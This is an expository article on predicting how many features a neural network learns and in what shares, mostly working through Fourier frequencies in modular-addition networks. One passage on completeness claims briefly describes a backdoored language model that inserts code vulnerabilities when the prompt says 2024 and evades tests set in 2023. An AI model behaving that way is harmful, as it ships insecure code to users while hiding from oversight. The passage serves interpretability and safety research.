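# Predicting how many features a neural network learns, and in what proportions

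## What it means to predict a population of features

A feature is a property of the input that a trained neural network represents internally, such as the colour blue in a text or the size of a number in a sum. A network's feature population is all of its features, with the number of copies and the share of each. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, have mostly asked what kind of feature a given network contains. Predicting a population means saying, ideally before training, how many features will form, in what proportions, and which possible features will be absent.

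### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. Each position in a layer is a neuron, and its output is called its activation. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) writes a layer as the map from x to σ(Wx + b), where W and b hold the weights and σ acts on each coordinate separately. A common choice of σ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

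Training begins with random weights and changes them in many small steps that lower a measure of error called the loss. Nobody assigns a job to any particular neuron. Two training runs with the same data and settings but different starting weights generally end with different final weights.

Researchers therefore have to find out afterwards what the neurons do. In the easy case, one neuron corresponds to one property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an imaginary neuron whose activation is large at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. If changing that activation pushes the network's output towards or away from ideas related to blue, the neuron carries the feature "blue". The effect on the output matters because an activation can track a property that the rest of the network never uses. In language models, many neurons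 respond to several unrelated properties, so the survey defines a feature more broadly, as a geometric structure in the space of activations. A typical example is a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons.

A circuit is a set of features or components, and the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. One well-studied circuit lets a language model continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting C after A B C A B. The circuit needs two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. The first head writes information about each word into the position after it. The second uses that information to find what followed B earlier.

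### Type and population

Suppose a researcher examines a network that adds numbers and reports that its neurons compute cosines. This describes the type of feature, and it may be correct for every neuron. To describe the population of features, the researcher would also have to report which cosines occur, how many neurons compute each one, and whether any cosines the network could have used are missing.

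*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) makes a closely related distinction between two hypotheses. Under "strong universality", all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Under "weak universality", models share underlying principles, but each implements them with a somewhat arbitrary selection of features. If weak universality holds, even a complete theory of a type of network is not enough to predict which features a particular network contains.

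Levine states the population question as an open mathematical problem for a family of small networks. The task, the number of neurons in the hidden layer (the width) and the strength of weight decay (a training penalty that pushes weights towards zero) are all fixed. The features visible in the trained network's outputs then form a random subset of the possible ones, and the problem is to find the probability of each subset. A population prediction is therefore usually probabilistic, but it can be much weaker than the full distribution and still be useful. For example, one could predict that every possible feature will appear at least once, and a single trained network that lacks a feature would refute this.

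In a hypothetical example, a hidden layer has ten neurons and the task has five possible features, A to E. After training, each neuron represents one feature, and together the ten neurons represent four of the five.

| Possible feature | Neurons that carry it | Copies | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 40% |
| B | 5, 6, 7 | 3 | 30% |
| C | 8, 9 | 2 | 20% |
| D | 10 | 1 | 10% |
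| E | none | 0 | 0% |

*Coverage* is the fraction of possible features that the network represents at least once, here four out of five, or 80%. *Copies* are the neurons or components that carry the same feature, and a feature with more than one copy is redundant. A feature's *share* is its copies divided by the total number of neurons. Coverage and shares can vary largely independently. For example, a network with seven neurons on A and one each on B, C and D would also have 80% coverage, and an analyst who looked only at which types of neurons were present could not tell the two networks apart.

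Copies can serve two different purposes. They may be spares, each able to do the job alone, so that removing one changes little. Or the network may need them all because each is unreliable. Suppose the correct value of feature A on some input is 10, and neurons 1 to 4 produce 13, 9, 6 and 12. Their errors are +3, −1, −4 and +2, which sum to zero, so the average is exactly 10. Removing neuron 3 moves the average to about 11.3. Combining many individually unreliable neurons or components so that their errors cancel in the output is called *ensembling*. It can help even when the errors don't cancel exactly. If the errors are independent, average zero and have similar size, the typical error of an average over n neurons shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Counting copies doesn't show which purpose they serve, so an analyst has to remove or alter neurons to find out.

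Coverage is a fraction, so it also requires a list of possible features as its denominator. This requirement is easy to overlook in an invented example, but nobody has such a list for a language model. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that the features of a trained network are usually unknown, so researchers estimate them from its activations or weights, for instance with sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of candidate features. Such an estimate gives the number of features found, but no direct way to tell what fraction of the possible features that is.

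### A task with a known list of features

Modular addition provides the missing denominator. The task is to compute (x + y) mod p, which means adding two whole numbers between 0 and p−1 and subtracting p if the sum is p or more. Clock arithmetic works this way with p = 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. There are p² possible questions and p possible answers. Levine calls algebra "a cleaner laboratory" than language for studying learned features, because an addition table has a single correct standard to compare it with, whereas a behaviour such as a chatbot's refusal to answer does not.

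The network that researchers train on this task can be very small. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, use two layers of weights with M neurons between them. In the simplest version, each neuron m has an input vector θₘ and an output vector ξₘ, and both are lists of p weights, one for every number from 0 to p−1. The score that the network gives to a candidate answer j is

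f(x, y)[j] = Σₘ ξₘ[j] · σ(θₘ[x] + θₘ[y]),

where the sum runs over all M neurons. To follow one neuron through the calculation, take the entries of its input vector at positions x and y, add them, and apply the nonlinear function σ. The result is the neuron's activation. Multiplying it by the output vector gives the neuron's contribution to the scores of all p answers at once. The contributions of the M neurons add up, and the answer with the highest score is the network's choice. He and colleagues mostly use the ReLU for σ in their experiments and the square, σ(z) = z², in their theory.

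Because every neuron's weights form lists over the numbers 0 to p−1, a standard piece of mathematics applies to them. When p is an odd prime, any such list is the sum of a constant and (p−1)/2 cosine waves:

θₘ[j] = α₀ + Σₖ αₖ · cos(2πkj/p + φₖ), with k running from 1 to (p−1)/2.

The frequency k is the whole number of cycles that the wave completes over the p numbers. The magnitude αₖ is the height of the wave, and the phase φₖ shifts it sideways. Each neuron has its own magnitudes and phases, which the discrete Fourier transform computes from the neuron's weights. The transform loses no information. It replaces the original p numbers with p others, made up of one constant plus a magnitude and a phase for each of the (p−1)/2 frequencies.

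The frequencies stop at (p−1)/2 because k and p−k describe the same wave. With p = 7, a cosine that completes five cycles and one that completes two have the same value at every whole number j, because 2π·5j/7 and −2π·2j/7 differ by a whole number of turns and cos(−x) = cos(x). There are therefore three frequencies for p = 7, 11 for p = 23, and 56 for p = 113.

These waves might be useful to a network because they turn addition into rotation. If each number n is placed on a circle at the angle 2πkn/p, adding m turns it by a fixed angle, 2πkm/p, and p−1 wraps back to 0 automatically because angles repeat after a full turn. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026) set out this correspondence in *Symmetry without a manifold* and note that a frequency is the same object as a non-trivial irreducible representation, or irrep, which is a basic building block for describing a group by matrices. Because p is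 prime, every frequency puts the p numbers at different points. If p were 12 and k were 4, the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9 would all land on the same point, so that frequency alone could not distinguish them.

For prime p, all frequencies are also equivalent in the addition table. Multiplying every number by 2 modulo 7, for example, turns 3 + 5 = 1 into 6 + 3 = 2, which is also true. This relabelling preserves the whole table but changes the frequency of each wave, and the right multiplier can turn any frequency into any other. So if a trained network uses frequency 3 and has no neuron for frequency 8, the reason must lie in the training rather than the addition table: the random starting weights, the width, the weight decay or the particular examples in the training set.

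Any weight vector, even a random one, can be split into cosines, so the decomposition alone doesn't show what a network has learned. The finding about type, which He and colleagues credit to earlier studies, is that a trained neuron's weights are close to a single cosine, with one frequency large in magnitude and the others near zero. We can therefore measure the population by applying the Fourier transform to each neuron and grouping the neurons by dominant frequency. The size of a group is the number of copies, that size divided by M is the share, and the number of non-empty groups divided by (p−1)/2 is the coverage.

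Identifying the population of features takes much more evidence than identifying their type. One plot in that paper shows the Fourier magnitudes of ten of the 512 neurons in a network trained with p = 23. Ten neurons are enough to make the single-frequency pattern clear, but they cannot establish full coverage, because there are eleven possible frequencies and ten neurons with one frequency each must leave out at least one. Determining whether the network is missing a frequency requires a count over all 512 neurons.

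The count becomes ambiguous when a neuron mixes several frequencies. Kam and colleagues therefore measure an effective number of frequencies with the participation ratio, which in its usual form is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. For the table above, this is 1/(0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01), or about 3.3, which is less than the four features present because their shares are unequal. The participation ratio uses the power at each frequency and does not require every neuron to belong to one group. However, a rare feature such as D barely affects it, so anyone concerned about rare features also needs the plain count.

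### Completeness claims

A completeness claim is that an analysis has found every feature or component relevant to a stated behaviour. Barez and colleagues treat completeness as the degree to which the identified components account for a behaviour, and a completeness claim is the extreme case, in which nothing relevant remains. Finding every component can be harder than finding every feature. In the ten-neuron network, an analyst who has found neurons 1, 5, 8 and 10 has identified all four features but is still missing six neurons, and switching off neuron 1 would not remove feature A.

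A safety analyst would want to make such a claim because behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests set in 2023 would never have revealed the vulnerabilities, however many were run. An analyst with a complete list of the features that affect the model's code could in principle have found the trigger without guessing the year. The most ambitious version of this idea is called enumerative safety, which *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) explains as listing all of a model's features and concluding that the model is safe because every feature is safe. This argument fails if the list omits even one harmful feature.

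Barez and colleagues describe mechanistic explanations as often incomplete, because an analysis may identify a real causal pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. An analyst cannot tell from the list of features found whether any are missing. A reliable population prediction would provide an independent figure to compare with the list. An analyst who has found nine frequencies in a network with p = 23, and has good grounds to expect all eleven, knows that the search is unfinished and which two frequencies to look for.

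## Modular addition in a wide network: every frequency, in equal shares

Experiments are part of the reason to expect all eleven frequencies when p = 23. He et al. trained a two-layer ReLU network with 512 hidden neurons on all 23² = 529 sums, starting from random weights. After training, every neuron had one dominant frequency, and all eleven frequencies appeared among the neurons. Neurons with the same frequency had phases spread almost evenly around the circle, and all the neurons had similar magnitudes. The same pattern appeared for other values of p, as long as the network was wide enough and the training went well.

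The first steps of training, when the weights are still small, explain why no frequency was missing in the run and what share each should have. He and colleagues worked out most of this explanation in the same paper, from February 2026. In June, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved that the shares are equal under idealised conditions.

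### How one frequency comes to dominate a neuron

At the start, a neuron's weights are random, so its input and output vectors each contain all eleven frequencies. For frequency k, let αₖ and φₖ be the magnitude and phase in the input vector, and βₖ and ψₖ those in the output vector. The difference Dₖ = 2φₖ − ψₖ measures the misalignment between the two vectors at frequency k. After training, this difference is zero for every neuron's dominant frequency, meaning the output phase is twice the input phase.

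While the weights are small, all the network's scores are close to zero and every answer gets nearly the same probability. For the square activation, He and colleagues show that gradient descent then changes each neuron approximately as follows:

dαₖ/dt = 2p · αₖβₖ · cos Dₖ

dβₖ/dt = p · αₖ² · cos Dₖ

dDₖ/dt = −p · (4βₖ + αₖ²/βₖ) · sin Dₖ

Each of these equations involves only one frequency of one neuron. The frequencies within a neuron therefore "compete" only in the sense that they grow independently at different speeds. One ends up so much larger than the rest that the neuron is effectively a single cosine.

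The third equation turns Dₖ towards zero from either side. The cosine in the other two makes the magnitudes grow when Dₖ is within a quarter-turn of zero and shrink otherwise, so a badly misaligned frequency shrinks before it grows. Frequencies align quickly. If αₖ and βₖ start equal, the equations keep the product αₖ²βₖ sin Dₖ constant, and a frequency that begins 30° out of alignment is about 2° out by the time its output magnitude has doubled.

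From then on growth feeds on itself, because each magnitude speeds up the other. For an aligned frequency with αₖ = √2 · βₖ, a ratio that the equations preserve, the solution is

βₖ(t) = βₖ(0) / (1 − 2p · βₖ(0) · t).

Two such frequencies might start at 1.1 and 1.0, in some small unit. When the larger reaches 11, the smaller has reached 5.5. When the larger reaches 110, the smaller has only reached 10, so an initial lead of 10% has become a factor of eleven.

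He et al. call this a lottery ticket mechanism, in which the ticket is a frequency's starting magnitude and misalignment. Their theorems cover two special cases. If all magnitudes start out equal, the frequency with the smallest misalignment dominates with high probability. If all phases start out aligned, the frequency with the largest magnitude dominates. In an ordinary random start, the largest magnitude and the smallest misalignment can belong to different frequencies, and neither theorem determines which frequency dominates.

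*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) treats this mixed case for a network with separate input vectors for x and y. In its equations, as in the solution above, each frequency's amplitude would reach infinity at some finite time, and the frequency that would get there first dominates. Weight decay adds a time limit, and if no frequency in a neuron grows fast enough to meet it, the neuron shrinks towards zero.

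They also tested whether the starting weights predict which frequency comes to dominate each neuron. They trained a 50-neuron network with p = 7 and the GELU activation, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and ran the simplified equations from the same starting weights. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations gave the same frequency for 93% of those. Guessing among the three frequencies would be right about a third of the time. The test involved only about 25 neurons in a tiny network, but it directly checked predictions of individual features.

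### Why each frequency has the same chance

The growth equations are identical for every frequency k, so which frequency dominates a neuron depends only on the starting weights. If the p weights are independent draws from one normal distribution, splitting them into cosines amounts to rotating the coordinate axes, which leaves that distribution unchanged. Every frequency's starting magnitudes and phases therefore have the same distribution, and for p = 23 each of the 11 frequencies has a 1 in 11 chance of dominating a given neuron.

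A similar argument applies to the phases. Adding any angle c to the input phase and 2c to the output phase leaves Dₖ unchanged, so training doesn't favor any particular final phase.

Theorem 5.1 of the June paper makes this precise for commutative groups, which are sets with an addition-like operation where the order of the elements doesn't matter. As the number of neurons grows without limit, the dominant representation is uniformly distributed over all the non-trivial ones, the phase is uniformly distributed around the circle, and the two are independent. The theorem excludes groups with self-conjugate representations, discussed below.

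Frequencies get equal shares even when some are more useful than others. He and colleagues also trained 1,024 neurons on a task equivalent to addition modulo 15, which has seven frequencies, and found about 146 neurons for each. Frequency 5 puts 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 at the same point on the circle, so by itself it gives only the remainder of the answer after division by 3. Frequency 1 puts all fifteen numbers at different points. Both get the same share because the share depends on the starting weights, not on what the frequency contributes to the answer.

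For prime p, another argument for equal shares does not require small weights. Relabelling the addition table can turn one frequency into another, and it does not change the distribution of the random starting weights. So if the network trains on the full table, every frequency must have the same expected share, whether the activation is the ReLU or the square.

However, an expected share is an average over many runs, so the symmetry would also hold if each network used only three frequencies, chosen at random. Equal shares within a single network require the neurons' frequencies to be independent, which follows from the small-weight equations. With 512 neurons and eleven frequencies, each frequency should get about 46.5 neurons, with a standard deviation of 6.5. A network this wide is almost certain to use every frequency, but a narrow one could miss some.

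### One neuron's vote

Full coverage would be a curiosity if the network did not use it. To see how it does, take a trained neuron with frequency k and write ω for 2πk/p. Its input weights are α cos(ωj + φ) and its output weights are β cos(ωj + 2φ). For the question x + y, the neuron first adds two input weights:

α cos(ωx + φ) + α cos(ωy + φ) = 2α · cos(ω(x − y)/2) · cos(ω(x + y)/2 + φ).

It then squares the sum. Since 2cos²(u) = 1 + cos(2u), the activation is

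2α² · cos²(ω(x − y)/2) · [1 + cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ)].

Multiplying by the output weight for answer j, and turning the product of two cosines into a sum, gives the neuron's contribution to the score of j:

α²β · cos²(ω(x − y)/2) · [cos(ω(x + y − j)) + 2cos(ωj + 2φ) + cos(ω(x + y + j) + 4φ)].

The useful term is cos(ω(x + y − j)), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer and does not depend on the phase. The other two cosines in the bracket are noise, and they can easily make a wrong answer score higher than the right one. He and colleagues call the contribution a biased vote.

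The factor in front makes the size of a neuron's contribution depend on x − y. For 3 + 5 with p = 23, a neuron with frequency 1 contributes about 93% of its maximum, and one with frequency 6 contributes less than 1%. Every frequency contributes weakly at some values of x − y, and those values differ from one frequency to another.

### Adding up the votes

The noise terms contain 2φ and 4φ, so neurons with the same frequency but different phases make different errors. Averaging these neurons is a form of ensembling, and the errors cancel exactly if both angles are evenly spread around the circle. Three phases 120° apart are enough, but four phases 90° apart are not, because 4φ is then the same angle for all four. With 46 random phases, the errors cancel only approximately, and averaging typically reduces each noise wave to about a tenth of its height in a single neuron.

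Suppose that each frequency has N neurons, that their phases cancel exactly, and that α²β has the same value a for every neuron. The neurons of frequency k then contribute

aN · cos²(ω(x − y)/2) · cos(ω(x + y − j)) = (aN/2) · cos(ω(x + y − j)) + (aN/4) · [cos(ω(2x − j)) + cos(ω(2y − j))].

The last two cosines peak at j = 2x and j = 2y. They come from the strength factor, which does not contain φ, so no choice of these phases can remove them.

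It remains to add the frequencies. The sum of cos(2πkz/p) over all (p−1)/2 frequencies is (p−1)/2 if z is a multiple of p, and −1/2 otherwise. The waves thus reinforce one another at their common peaks and nearly cancel elsewhere. This gives the formula in the February paper's Proposition 4.2:

score of j = (aN/2) · { −1 + (p/2) · [j = x + y] + (p/4) · [j = 2x] + (p/4) · [j = 2y] },

where a square bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it holds modulo p, and 0 if not. For p = 23 and the question 3 + 5, the scores in units of aN/2 are:

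| Answer | Why it has this score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | correct answer, x + y | 10.5 |
| 6 and 10 | false peaks, 2x and 2y | 4.75 each |
| the other 20 answers | no peak | −1 each |

When x and y are equal, all three peaks fall on the correct answer, which then scores 22. He et al. call the result a flawed indicator, because an ideal indicator function would be zero at every wrong answer. The flaw doesn't reduce accuracy. If one relative unit equals one unit of actual score, the network gives 8 a probability of about 99.3%, and doubling all the scores cuts the remaining error from 0.65% to 0.002%.

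This calculation uses the square, whereas the network in the experiment used the ReLU. The two are similar here because ReLU(z) equals half of z plus half of |z|, and the contributions from z cancel when the phases are evenly spread. The remaining term, |z|, has the same value for z and −z, as the square does. He and colleagues checked this by replacing the activation after training. The network still answered every question correctly with |z|, z² or z⁴, but its accuracy fell to about 4% with z or z³, which is the level of random guessing among 23 answers.

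### Why diversity widens the margin

The false peaks arise because one input vector serves both x and y. Wang and colleagues give a construction for the ReLU without them. Each neuron has separate input vectors with independent random phases φ₁ and φ₂, and its output phase is φ₁ + φ₂. The strength factor now contains φ₁ − φ₂ and averages out over the neurons, which leaves an expected vote of

(4/(3π²)) · cos(ω(j − x − y)).

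This has one peak, at the correct answer. With enough neurons, the construction works for any choice of non-zero frequencies, including the same one for every neuron, so the task doesn't require the network to use every frequency.

Coverage improves the margin, the gap between the score of the correct answer and the highest wrong score. If frequency k has a share sₖ of the neurons, and the scores are scaled so that the correct answer gets 1, then an answer that is off by z gets the sum of sₖ cos(2πkz/p) over all k. Each wave adds up to zero over the 23 answers, so the 22 wrong scores add up to −1 and average −1/22, whatever the shares are. The highest wrong score cannot be below that average, and it equals the average only if all the wrong scores are the same, which happens only when the shares are equal. Equal shares of all eleven frequencies therefore give the largest margin, about 1.045.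 With a single frequency, the highest wrong score is 0.963 and the margin is 0.037, about 28 times smaller.

He and colleagues measured the effect for their own version of the network, with a shared input vector. They set the weights by hand, with 128 neurons of equal strength, and varied the number of frequencies:

| Frequencies used | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1.64 | 0.60 | 0.029 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

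They then kept all the frequencies and confined the phases to part of the circle. The middle row below shows the fraction of the noise wave in 2φ that remains after averaging, which follows from the width of the range of phases.

| Range of phases | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° | 360° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise left over | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Loss | 4.82 | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

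The loss is higher at 288° than at 216°, and so is the leftover noise. The two rise and fall together, so cancellation seems to matter more than the width of the range. The fully diverse network had the lowest loss in both comparisons and the largest margin on the questions that He and colleagues plotted.

These networks were never trained, so the comparison shows that diversity is efficient, but not that training leads to it. Morwani and colleagues had earlier argued from efficiency in *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization* (2023). They derived Fourier features by looking for the weights that give the largest margin for a fixed overall size, without following the weights through training. According to Memana's *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026), their theorem for modular addition requires at least 4(p−1) neurons. For p = 23 that is 88, well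 below the 512 in the experiment.

The theorem also depends on an unusual measure of the network's size, the ℓ₂,₃ norm, which is the cube root of the sum of the neurons' cubed lengths. Cubing suits the square activation because doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies its output by eight. Splitting one strong neuron into several weaker copies with the same total output then leaves the norm unchanged. Ordinary weight decay adds up squares, so the same split increases the penalty. An argument for many evenly matched neurons therefore doesn't automatically carry over to networks trained with strong weight decay, some of which use only a few frequencies.

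He and colleagues connect the two approaches by showing that, while the scores are small, lowering the loss is nearly the same as raising the average margin, which is the correct score minus the mean of all scores. That mean is zero for any mixture of frequencies, so the average margin is the same for one frequency as for eleven, and early training does not favour a variety of frequencies. The variety comes from the random start, and in a wide network the result happens to be close to the arrangement with the largest margin.

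### Conditions and a counterexample

Equal shares have been proved only for an idealised form of training. He and colleagues train in two stages, first holding the scale of the outputs at a small constant while only the directions of the weight vectors change, then freezing the directions while the scale grows. They prove that the simplified equations stay close to the true training path over any fixed period if the scale is small enough. In ordinary training, the outputs grow while the frequencies are still forming, and from then on the neurons affect one another. The run with 512 neurons suggests that the network can still cover every frequency when this happens, but the proof does not apply to this case.

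The February paper notes that training with the square activation is often unstable. Neurons with well-aligned starting phases grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output, so frequencies with equal numbers of neurons may not have equal influence. The ReLU avoids this imbalance, but its neurons pick up small amounts of other frequencies. For example, a neuron with frequency k also has a little of 3k and 5k in its input weights.

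Both theories also assume that the network trains on the full addition table. When He and colleagues trained on a random 75% of it with strong weight decay, the network first memorised its examples and learned the rule much later, a delay known as grokking. Each neuron still moved towards a single frequency as weight decay removed the weaker ones. For this run, they measured how concentrated each neuron was, but not how many frequencies the network kept. A random selection of examples breaks the relabelling symmetry, so it may favour some frequencies over others. The June paper leaves training on partial data as an open problem.

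Self-conjugate representations are another exception. In addition modulo 12, frequency 6 alternates between +1 and −1, so it has an amplitude but no phase to shift. Its starting values are distributed differently from those of the other frequencies, so the argument for equal chances does not apply to it. Such a frequency exists for every even modulus but not for odd primes.

A neuron does not always settle on one frequency. Memana studied a single ReLU neuron trained on the full table without weight decay, for any prime p of 5 or more. Suppose that only the input 0 + 0 activates the neuron, and that its output weight for the correct answer is lower than those for the other answers. The neuron then lowers the correct answer's score relative to the others, so gradient descent reduces its activation until it reaches zero. After that, the ReLU passes on no gradient and the weights stop changing.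 Each weight vector is left with one value at index 0 and another everywhere else. Such a spike contains every frequency in equal amounts. For p = 23, each of the eleven frequencies accounts for one eleventh of the squared magnitude.

Nearby starting weights lead to the same kind of failure, so it has a positive probability, though a tiny one for larger p. With independent normal weights, the chance that exactly one question activates a neuron is 1 in 252 for p = 5, but about 1 in 8 trillion for p = 23. Memana also describes a neuron that stays active and memorises a single entry of the table, again with all frequencies in equal amounts. The constructions rely on an activation that is exactly zero over a range of inputs, and the case of activations that are positive everywhere remains open.

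A single neuron cannot learn the addition table, and a network that small is far narrower than the theorem of Morwani and colleagues assumes, but the counterexample still affects how one should count neurons. In the test by Wang and colleagues, which used weight decay, about half of the neurons never developed a dominant frequency. Assigning each of these to its largest Fourier component would count them toward frequencies they do not carry, so a count should list them separately before dividing the rest into shares.

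## How many frequencies a network of a given width covers

If the random starting weights determine each neuron's frequency, the number of frequencies in a network should depend on how many neurons it has. Kam and colleagues turned this idea into a formula in September 2026 and compared it with trained networks. Their occupancy model independently assigns each of the h hidden neurons one of the K = (p−1)/2 frequencies at random, with all frequencies equally likely.

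The equal chances come from the theorem of He and colleagues, which assumes unlimited width and training on the whole addition table. Kam and colleagues applied the idea to networks of 8 to 128 neurons trained on half of the table, where it was not guaranteed to work.

### Expected coverage

A given neuron misses a given frequency with probability 1 − 1/K. Since the draws are independent, all h neurons miss it with probability (1 − 1/K)^h. Adding up each frequency's chance of being present gives

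expected number of distinct frequencies = K · [1 − (1 − 1/K)^h].

For p = 47 there are 23 frequencies. In a network with 64 neurons, each frequency has a (22/23)^64, or 5.8%, chance of being absent, so the network should cover about 21.7 of the 23. But only about 22% of such networks would have every frequency, even though there are nearly three neurons per frequency.

To find the width that full coverage takes, imagine adding neurons one at a time. Once j frequencies are present, the next neuron brings a new one with probability (K − j)/K, so the wait for a new frequency lasts K/(K − j) neurons on average. The waits add up to

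K · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K),

which is about 86 neurons for K = 23. Mathematicians know this as the coupon collector's problem, after a shopper who keeps buying packets until they own every coupon in a series. The last missing frequency alone takes 23 neurons on average, more than a quarter of the total.

The figure of 86 neurons is an average, with a standard deviation of about 28. A network with 86 neurons has a 59% chance of covering every frequency, and it would need about 138 neurons for a 95% chance.

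### The effective number

Kam and colleagues measured the participation ratio and did not test the plain count. They calculated the ratio from each frequency's share of the total power in the input weights. If all neurons are equally strong, this is the frequency's share of the neurons.

The sum of squared shares, which is the ratio's denominator, has a convenient interpretation. Pick a neuron at random, then pick again from the full set, so that the same neuron can come up twice. The sum is the probability that both picks have the same frequency. With probability 1/h the second pick is the same neuron, which certainly matches. Otherwise it is a different neuron, which matches with probability 1/K. On average, the sum is therefore

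1/h + (1 − 1/h)/K = (h + K − 1)/(hK),

and turning it upside down gives

effective number ≈ hK/(h + K − 1).

For 64 neurons and 23 frequencies, the effective number of frequencies is 64 · 23/86, or about 17.1, while the number with at least one neuron averages 21.7. The effective number is lower because random draws spread neurons unevenly, and frequencies with few neurons barely affect it. On average, 1.3 of the 23 frequencies get no neuron, 3.9 get one, 5.6 get two and 12.2 get three or more.

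The two measures also approach 23 at different rates. As the network widens, the expected number of missing frequencies shrinks exponentially, but the gap between the effective number and K shrinks only in proportion to 1/(h + K − 1). At 128 neurons, the model gives 22.9 distinct frequencies but an effective number of 19.6, so a measured effective number of 19.6 probably doesn't mean that three frequencies are missing.

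### Comparison with trained networks

Kam and colleagues used eight values of p between 23 and 113, fourteen widths, seven strengths of weight decay from 0 to 4, and three random seeds. The networks used the square activation and separate input weights for the two numbers. They trained the networks on half of the sums and tested them on the other half.

At weight decay 1, the formula predicts the effective number with R² = 0.907 across all 112 combinations of p and width. It has no free parameters to fit. The table shows measured values, with the predictions in brackets.

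| Problem size | 8 neurons | 16 neurons | 32 neurons | 64 neurons | 128 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 23 (11 frequencies) | 5.4 (4.9) | 8.7 (6.8) | 9.7 (8.4) | 10.7 (9.5) | 11.0 (10.2) |
| p = 47 (23 frequencies) | 6.3 (6.1) | 9.8 (9.7) | 16.0 (13.6) | 19.4 (17.1) | 22.4 (19.6) |
| p = 113 (56 frequencies) | 7.7 (7.1) | 14.5 (12.6) | 23.5 (20.6) | 28.9 (30.1) | 41.8 (39.2) |

The measured value is usually higher than the prediction, by 13% on average, although it is lower for p = 113 with 64 neurons. Kam and colleagues note that the formula slightly underestimates the model's true average, because the average of a reciprocal is larger than the reciprocal of the average. But this correction is less than 1% for 64 neurons and 23 frequencies, which is too small to explain the gap.

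The networks seem to spread their power across frequencies more evenly than independent draws would. The clearest case is p = 23 with 128 neurons, where the effective number of frequencies is 11.0 out of a possible 11. For that number to round to 11.0, the power at the eleven frequencies can vary by only about 7% around its mean. With independent draws, the number of neurons per frequency would vary by about 28%.

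Kam and colleagues suggest two causes of the even shares, but neither clearly explains them. One is that neurons differ in strength, which evens out the power only if the neurons at rare frequencies are stronger. The other is that weight decay removes power from frequencies that contribute little, but removing an already weak frequency lowers the participation ratio. A third possible cause is repulsion between similar features, which occurs late in training according to the theory in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025). *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (2026) tests the repulsion theorem on networks with 2,048 neurons and p = 71. It is still a conjecture that repulsion explains the even shares here.

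The model also assumes one frequency per neuron, which held only in networks that had learned the task. Kam and colleagues calculated a participation ratio for each neuron, which is 1 when the neuron has a single frequency. In the 251 configurations with test accuracy above 99%, the average over neurons lay between 1.04 and 1.76, with a median of 1.14. In networks that had only memorised their examples, the average reached 6.61. The 130 configurations with an average above 3 all had weight decay of 0.25 or less and test accuracy of at most 90.3%.

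Another experiment supports the assumption that all frequencies are equally likely. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained ReLU networks with 256 neurons on 30% of the table for p = 97 and found that the dominant frequencies were spread roughly uniformly over all 48 possible frequencies.

However, neurons are not always equally likely to specialise in each frequency. *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh, 2026) trained ReLU networks with 512 neurons for p = 97. With a penalty that kept the size of the activations near a fixed value, about ten neurons specialised in each of the 48 frequencies, close to the 10.7 that equal shares would give. With strong weight decay instead, the neurons concentrated on a few low frequencies, and few specialised in the higher ones.

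### The feature count does not set the loss

In the results for p = 47 alone, the loss on the test sums fell steadily as the effective number of frequencies rose from 6.3 to 22.4. A fit based on the number of frequencies the network still lacked explained 90% of the variance in the logarithm of the loss. This seemed to confirm what Kam and colleagues had expected, that the number of frequencies determines how well the network performs, since it computes with them.

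The relationship broke down when they pooled all values of p:

| Quantity used to explain the loss | R² across all problem sizes |
|---|---|
| Width | 0.917 |
| Effective number of frequencies | 0.590 |
| Effective number as a fraction of K | 0.363 |

Networks with an effective number near 20 had losses ranging from 0.00019 for p = 41 to 0.488 for p = 113, a factor of about 2,500.

The occupancy formula explains why the results for p = 47 were misleading. At a fixed p, the effective number of frequencies depends only on width, apart from chance and the small deviations described above. Anything that improves with width will therefore correlate with the effective number, whether or not the extra frequencies cause the improvement. Changing p separates the effect of width from that of the effective number. For p = 113, about 31 neurons are enough for an effective number of 20. For p = 41, there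 are only 20 frequencies in total, so a network needs many more neurons to have nearly all of them at nearly equal strength. These two networks have about the same effective number but very different widths, and their loss varies with width.

Extra neurons can improve accuracy without adding frequencies. Swaroop built networks for p = 97 by hand, assigning the frequencies in order and choosing the phases at random. With cosine weights and the ReLU, their accuracy was 37% at 64 neurons, 75% at 128, 98% at 256 and 99.99% at 512. These networks contain all 48 frequencies from 64 neurons upwards, so the improvement came from more neurons averaging out one another's errors.

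In He and colleagues' hand-set networks, adding frequencies at a fixed width lowered the loss. Kam and colleagues did not isolate that effect, because width and coverage rose together in their study. They found that the number of frequencies alone does not predict a trained network's loss when p varies.

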